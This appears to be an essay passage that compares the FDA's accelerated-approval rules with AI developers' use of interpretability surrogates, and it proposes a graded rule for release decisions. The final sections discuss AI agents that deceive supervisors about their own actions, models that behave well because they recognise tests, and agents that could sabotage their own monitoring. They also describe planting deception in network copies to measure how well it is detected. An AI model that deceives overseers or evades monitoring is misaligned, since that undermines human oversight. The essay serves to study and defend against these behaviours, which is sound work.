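The FDA can use a faster withdrawal procedure if a company neglects its confirmatory trial, if the trial fails to show a benefit, if other evidence indicates that the drug is not shown to be safe or effective, or if the company advertises the drug misleadingly. The agency must explain the proposed withdrawal, invite public comment and allow an appeal to the commissioner or to a senior official who took no part in the proposal. The company can also request a meeting and, if no advisory committee has yet considered the case, a committee hearing.

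*Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) reports that companies have contested only three proposed withdrawals. Withdrawal took 11 months for bevacizumab in breast cancer, 30 months for Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, and seven months under the new powers for Pepaxto, a myeloma drug. An FDA table shows that Pepaxto was withdrawn under the faster procedure in April 2024, while two other cancer drugs, panobinostat and tazemetostat, were withdrawn in August 2026 under an older rule that companies use to request withdrawal themselves.

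After a failed trial, a drug's approval continues until someone decides to withdraw it. Lurbinectedin (Zepzelca) stayed on sale after its first failed trial, and when the next trial also failed, the company itself moved to withdraw the drug's second-line use in small cell lung cancer, according to Fierce Pharma's *Jazz to withdraw Zepzelca with FDA in second-line small cell lung cancer*.

### Late trials, weak surrogates and early access

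Critics of accelerated approval have complained most about late confirmatory trials. In 2022 government inspectors found that 35 of the 104 drugs with unfinished trials had trials past their original completion dates. Eglovitch (2023), in *Study*, describes research on approvals from 2012 to 2021, in which more than half of the confirmatory studies missed their due dates and companies faced few consequences.

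The situation has improved, though trials still run late. Dardouri and DiStefano, in *THE SCALE OF PROLONGED UNCERTAINTY*, found 24 overdue requirements in January 2026. Half were less than about five months late, but seven were more than a year late, including one that was almost five years late. Kaltenboeck and her co-authors cite an analysis in which the average time from accelerated to full approval of a cancer drug fell from 4.3 years in 1992–2013 to 2.3 years in 2014–2024. Some of that fall may be an artefact, because a drug approved in 2022 could enter the average only if it received full approval quickly. The fall also began before the reform, so the new law can't be the only cause.

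Other critics question the surrogates themselves. The FDA publishes a list of surrogates that it has accepted or might accept. In 2024 Joshua Wallach and colleagues looked for published meta-analyses linking 37 of them, all for chronic diseases other than cancer, to outcomes that matter to patients. They found none for 22 of the 37. The agency may hold unpublished evidence, but doctors and patients can't examine it.

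The FDA has also approved drugs whose effect on the surrogate was very small. Kaltenboeck and colleagues describe Exondys 51, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease. It works by producing a shortened form of a missing protein. Key FDA staff thought the protein would have to reach at least 10% of its normal level to make a benefit reasonably likely. The drug achieved less than 1%, but the FDA approved it in 2016.

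The approval of the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm is more troubling. Trials had already measured the drug's effect on patients' condition, and the FDA's advisers voted against regular approval because the results were inadequate. In 2021 the FDA instead granted accelerated approval because the drug removed a protein from the brain, and three of the advisers resigned. A surrogate is meant to be used while the effect on the true endpoint is unknown. An AI developer would make the same mistake if reassuring attribution graphs led it to release a model that had failed a behavioural test.

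Surrogates also support many approvals that do not carry this obligation to confirm the benefit. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a study of two decades of approvals for adult cancers, most of which were regular approvals that extended a drug to a new use based on a surrogate. The FDA does sometimes refuse approval. *Summit shares fall as FDA rejects closely watched PD-1/VEGF drug* (Gardner, 2026) reports that on 15 November 2026 it rejected ivonescimab for a type of lung cancer. The drug had delayed progression by more than two months, but the FDA wanted evidence of longer survival.

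The main defence of accelerated approval is that people with fatal diseases can't wait. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had given 911,000 patients a total of 263,000 extra years of life by 2022, or about three and a half months each on average. They interviewed 15 people, including some from insurers, drug companies and patient groups, and most wanted to keep the system. They feared that the alternative was approval based on safety alone, which would give companies little reason to find out whether their drugs work.

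An approval also doesn't oblige anyone else to rely on the surrogate. NICE, which advises the British health service on which treatments to pay for, requires evidence that the surrogate predicts survival or quality of life, with the uncertainty quantified. Guidance quoted in *Informed decision‐making* adds that an association among patients is not enough. By the same principle, a company buying an AI model could ask for more evidence than the developer needed to release it.

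### Matching the evidence to the risk

The FDA has a separate approach for judging computer models, which it set out for medical devices in final guidance in November 2023. The approach draws on a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. In January 2025 the agency proposed a similar framework for AI models that support decisions about drugs. BioSpace's *When Are Confirmatory Trials 'Underway'?* (2025) notes that the agency released this draft with its draft guidance on confirmatory trials.

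The draft has seven steps. A company states the question that the AI model will help to answer, defines the model's context of use and assesses the risk. It then plans how to show that the model is credible enough for that use, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate. If it isn't, the company can improve the model, collect other kinds of evidence or narrow the context of use.

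The risk assessment combines model influence, which is how much the model's output counts compared with the other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how bad it would be to get the answer wrong. In one of the draft's examples, an AI model would decide which patients can safely go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect and which must stay in hospital. The model's influence is high because nothing else determines who stays, and the consequence is high because a patient wrongly sent home might die. In another example, an AI system checks the volume of medicine in vials during manufacture. A mistake could again harm patients, but staff also test samples from each batch, so the model has less influence and needs less evidence.

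This framework transfers well to replacement models because it judges a model's credibility for a specific use. If an attribution graph only helps researchers choose which prompts to test, it has little influence on the decision to release a model, and a mediocre transcoder may be adequate. The transcoder has to be better if the graph is the only evidence that the model won't sabotage its own monitoring.

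### Where interpretability evidence enters AI safety decisions

AI developers already use interpretability in deciding whether to release a model. An early example is Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report published with the model in September 2025. Researchers used sparse autoencoders to look for internal changes that might explain the model's good behaviour in tests, and found representations related to suspicious or artificial situations. When they suppressed some of these in the original network, it misbehaved more often in certain tests. This result supported the hypothesis drawn from the surrogate, that the model behaved well partly because it recognised tests. The card also reports a much larger body of behavioural testing.

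In the European Union, developers of general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Under the code, developers of the most capable models commit to state-of-the-art evaluations of what a model can do and what it tends to do. The code's examples include benchmarks, attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and studies of how much a model helps people to do something dangerous. A developer could add evidence from a replacement model, but couldn't meet these commitments with attribution graphs alone. The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026, and the Act allows it to request access to a model and evaluate it. With that access, it can test the original network without depending on the developer's surrogate.

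None of these arrangements treats a finding from a surrogate model as sufficient evidence that an AI system is safe. The current research supports this caution. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that it is unclear whether current methods are suitable and sufficient for the failures that behavioural tests handle badly. It also lists false confidence from a partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety.

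### Rudin's objection

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case against relying on a surrogate in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argued that a surrogate must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original model completely, there would be no need for the original. If a surrogate agrees with the original 90% of the time, a person affected by one decision doesn't know whether that decision is among the other 10%, so they can't trust the surrogate or the original.

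A surrogate that agrees with the original model on every prediction might still use different information. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores and reported that the scores depended on race, even after accounting for age and criminal record. Rudin objected that COMPAS might use age in a more complicated way than their model allowed. Race could then appear to matter in the surrogate even if COMPAS did not use it directly.

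Her remedy was to use models that people can read directly. For predicting rearrest, she described a three-rule model based on age, sex and number of previous offences that was about as accurate as COMPAS. She proposed that nobody use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision when an interpretable one performs equally well.

An incomplete explanation can still be true, which is a fair answer to the claim that every explanation must be wrong. A railway map leaves out almost everything about a city but is right about which station comes next. Similarly, a replacement model might be reliable on whether one group of features affects an answer, and unreliable on much else. But this helps only if somebody has established which questions the surrogate is reliable on.

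Another reply is that nobody has an interpretable language model as capable as the opaque ones. Korznikov and colleagues' sparse transformer is much easier to read than an ordinary network, but far less capable. Rudin's rule would therefore not forbid using large language models, because it applies only when an equally good alternative exists. The lack of an alternative doesn't make explanations of these models more reliable, so developers must choose between imperfect explanations, behavioural tests and not using the model for that purpose.

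Interpretability researchers can also reply that ProPublica had access only to COMPAS's inputs and scores, whereas they can open the original network, suppress a feature and see what happens. This is the best of the replies, but it applies only to claims that researchers have tested this way. Rudin's objection applies as much to a claim based on the replacement model alone as it did to ProPublica's claim.

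### A graded rule

The following rule is a proposal, not an existing standard. It adapts the conditions of accelerated approval to findings from replacement models, and allows three uses:

| Use | What researchers must have | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest a hypothesis | The reconstruction gap, the share of influence from error terms and the number of prompts studied | When someone tests the hypothesis on the original |
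| Support a provisional decision | Successful interventions on the original for claims of the same kind, and a confirmatory test already under way | On a fixed date, unless the test succeeds |
| Stand alone | A trial-level association within a stated context of use, and a predicted effect above the threshold | When the context changes or an audit fails |

A hypothesis needs little support because a wrong one wastes only the time spent testing it, but it should not be a reason for releasing a model.

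For a provisional decision, researchers should write down in advance what result of the confirmatory test would count as success. The test has to measure the original network, since agreement with a second transcoder would confirm nothing. If the deadline passes without a successful result, permission should lapse automatically. The FDA's experience supports both starting the test early and ending permission automatically. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) describes a drug approved in 2021 on condition that the company carry out a safety study of 300 patients. By last autumn the study had enrolled 21. It concerned side effects rather than a surrogate, but in either case companies can easily postpone work they promise to do after approval.

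Automatically ending a drug's provisional approval would sometimes be cruel, since patients may depend on a drug whose trial is late for innocent reasons. Withdrawing an AI model also inconveniences its users, so a developer should make provisional decisions easy to reverse, for example by releasing the model to a limited group and keeping an older one available. Provisional decisions should also be rare, since researchers can usually test the original network first.

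Regulators and developers can accept a surrogate's findings without confirming them on the original only for the network, type of intervention and kinds of input that the validation covered. Further training changes the network, so they should confirm findings on the original again until researchers have repeated at least a sample of the validation tests. Even within those limits, researchers should keep checking randomly chosen predictions against the original.

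The FDA's two measures of risk determine how strict each requirement should be. If the surrogate finding is one of many reasons for a decision that would do little damage if wrong, a single well-chosen confirmatory test may be enough. If the finding is the main reason for a decision that could cause serious harm, researchers should complete the confirmatory test before the decision is made, just as the FDA may require full enrolment before it approves a drug.

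Whoever relies on the finding should also tell the people affected that it comes from a surrogate. In *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024) drew up a checklist for clinical trials whose main result is a surrogate. One item is to tell participants that the trial uses a surrogate. Manyara and colleagues looked for a published trial report that had done this well but found none, so they adapted an example from a trial plan.

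### Applying the rule to "no deceptive mechanism was found"

Suppose a developer wants to release an AI agent, and its researchers report that they found no deceptive mechanism in it. That report would be true even if they had hardly looked. The release decision depends on a different claim, that the network contains no such mechanism. To make that claim testable, the researchers have to define deception and say which situations the claim covers. They might define deception as the agent giving a user or supervisor a false account of its own actions, and limit the claim to software tasks of up to one day.

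If regulators and developers have only a set of attribution graphs with no suspicious features, the finding can only suggest hypotheses. They might then look more closely at prompts where error terms carry most of the influence, or test whether the agent reports its failures honestly.

To support a provisional decision, they must show that their method would probably have found a deceptive mechanism. They could train 20 copies of the network to deceive in various ways, mix them with unaltered copies, and give them all to a team that doesn't know which is which. If $p$ is the probability, before the search, that the network has such a mechanism, and $d$ is the chance that the method finds one that exists, then after an unsuccessful search the probability is

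$$\frac{p\,(1-d)}{p\,(1-d) + (1-p)},$$

assuming that the method never raises a false alarm. Let $p$ be 10%. If the team found 18 of the 20 planted mechanisms, the best estimate of $d$ is 90%, and the probability falls to about 1%. But 18 out of 20 is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 68%, which would leave it at about 3%. If the method finds only one mechanism in five, the probability barely changes, from 10% to about 8%.

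The planted mechanisms are themselves surrogates for naturally occurring ones. A network that learned to deceive over a long period of training might do it less obviously than a copy that researchers altered in a week, and the true detection rate would then be lower than the experiment suggests. Varying how researchers plant the mechanisms reduces this problem but can't remove it.

In the confirmatory test, researchers would put the original network in many situations where deceiving someone would help it complete its task, then compare its account of its actions with the records. If its account was honest in all of 30,000 independent cases, the developer could be 95% confident that it deceives in fewer than about one in 10,000 cases of that kind. The test provides much weaker evidence if the network can detect that it is being tested. The researchers should include tasks that closely resemble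 real use, and repeat some of the tests while suppressing any features that seem to detect testing.

With the detection experiment done and this test under way, the developer could reasonably release the agent to a limited group, with people reviewing its work, until a set date a few weeks away. The documentation should state how many planted mechanisms the team missed, how much influence the error terms had, and when the permission ends. If the agent has access to the developer's own monitoring systems, the test should be complete before release, because a mistake there could also hide the evidence of the mistake.

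The finding isn't yet reliable enough to be the only basis for any important decision. To validate it, researchers would need to search many networks for deceptive mechanisms and later learn, by independent means, which networks had them. Copies with planted mechanisms can provide some of these cases, but researchers would still need naturally occurring ones to learn whether success with planted mechanisms predicts success with natural ones.
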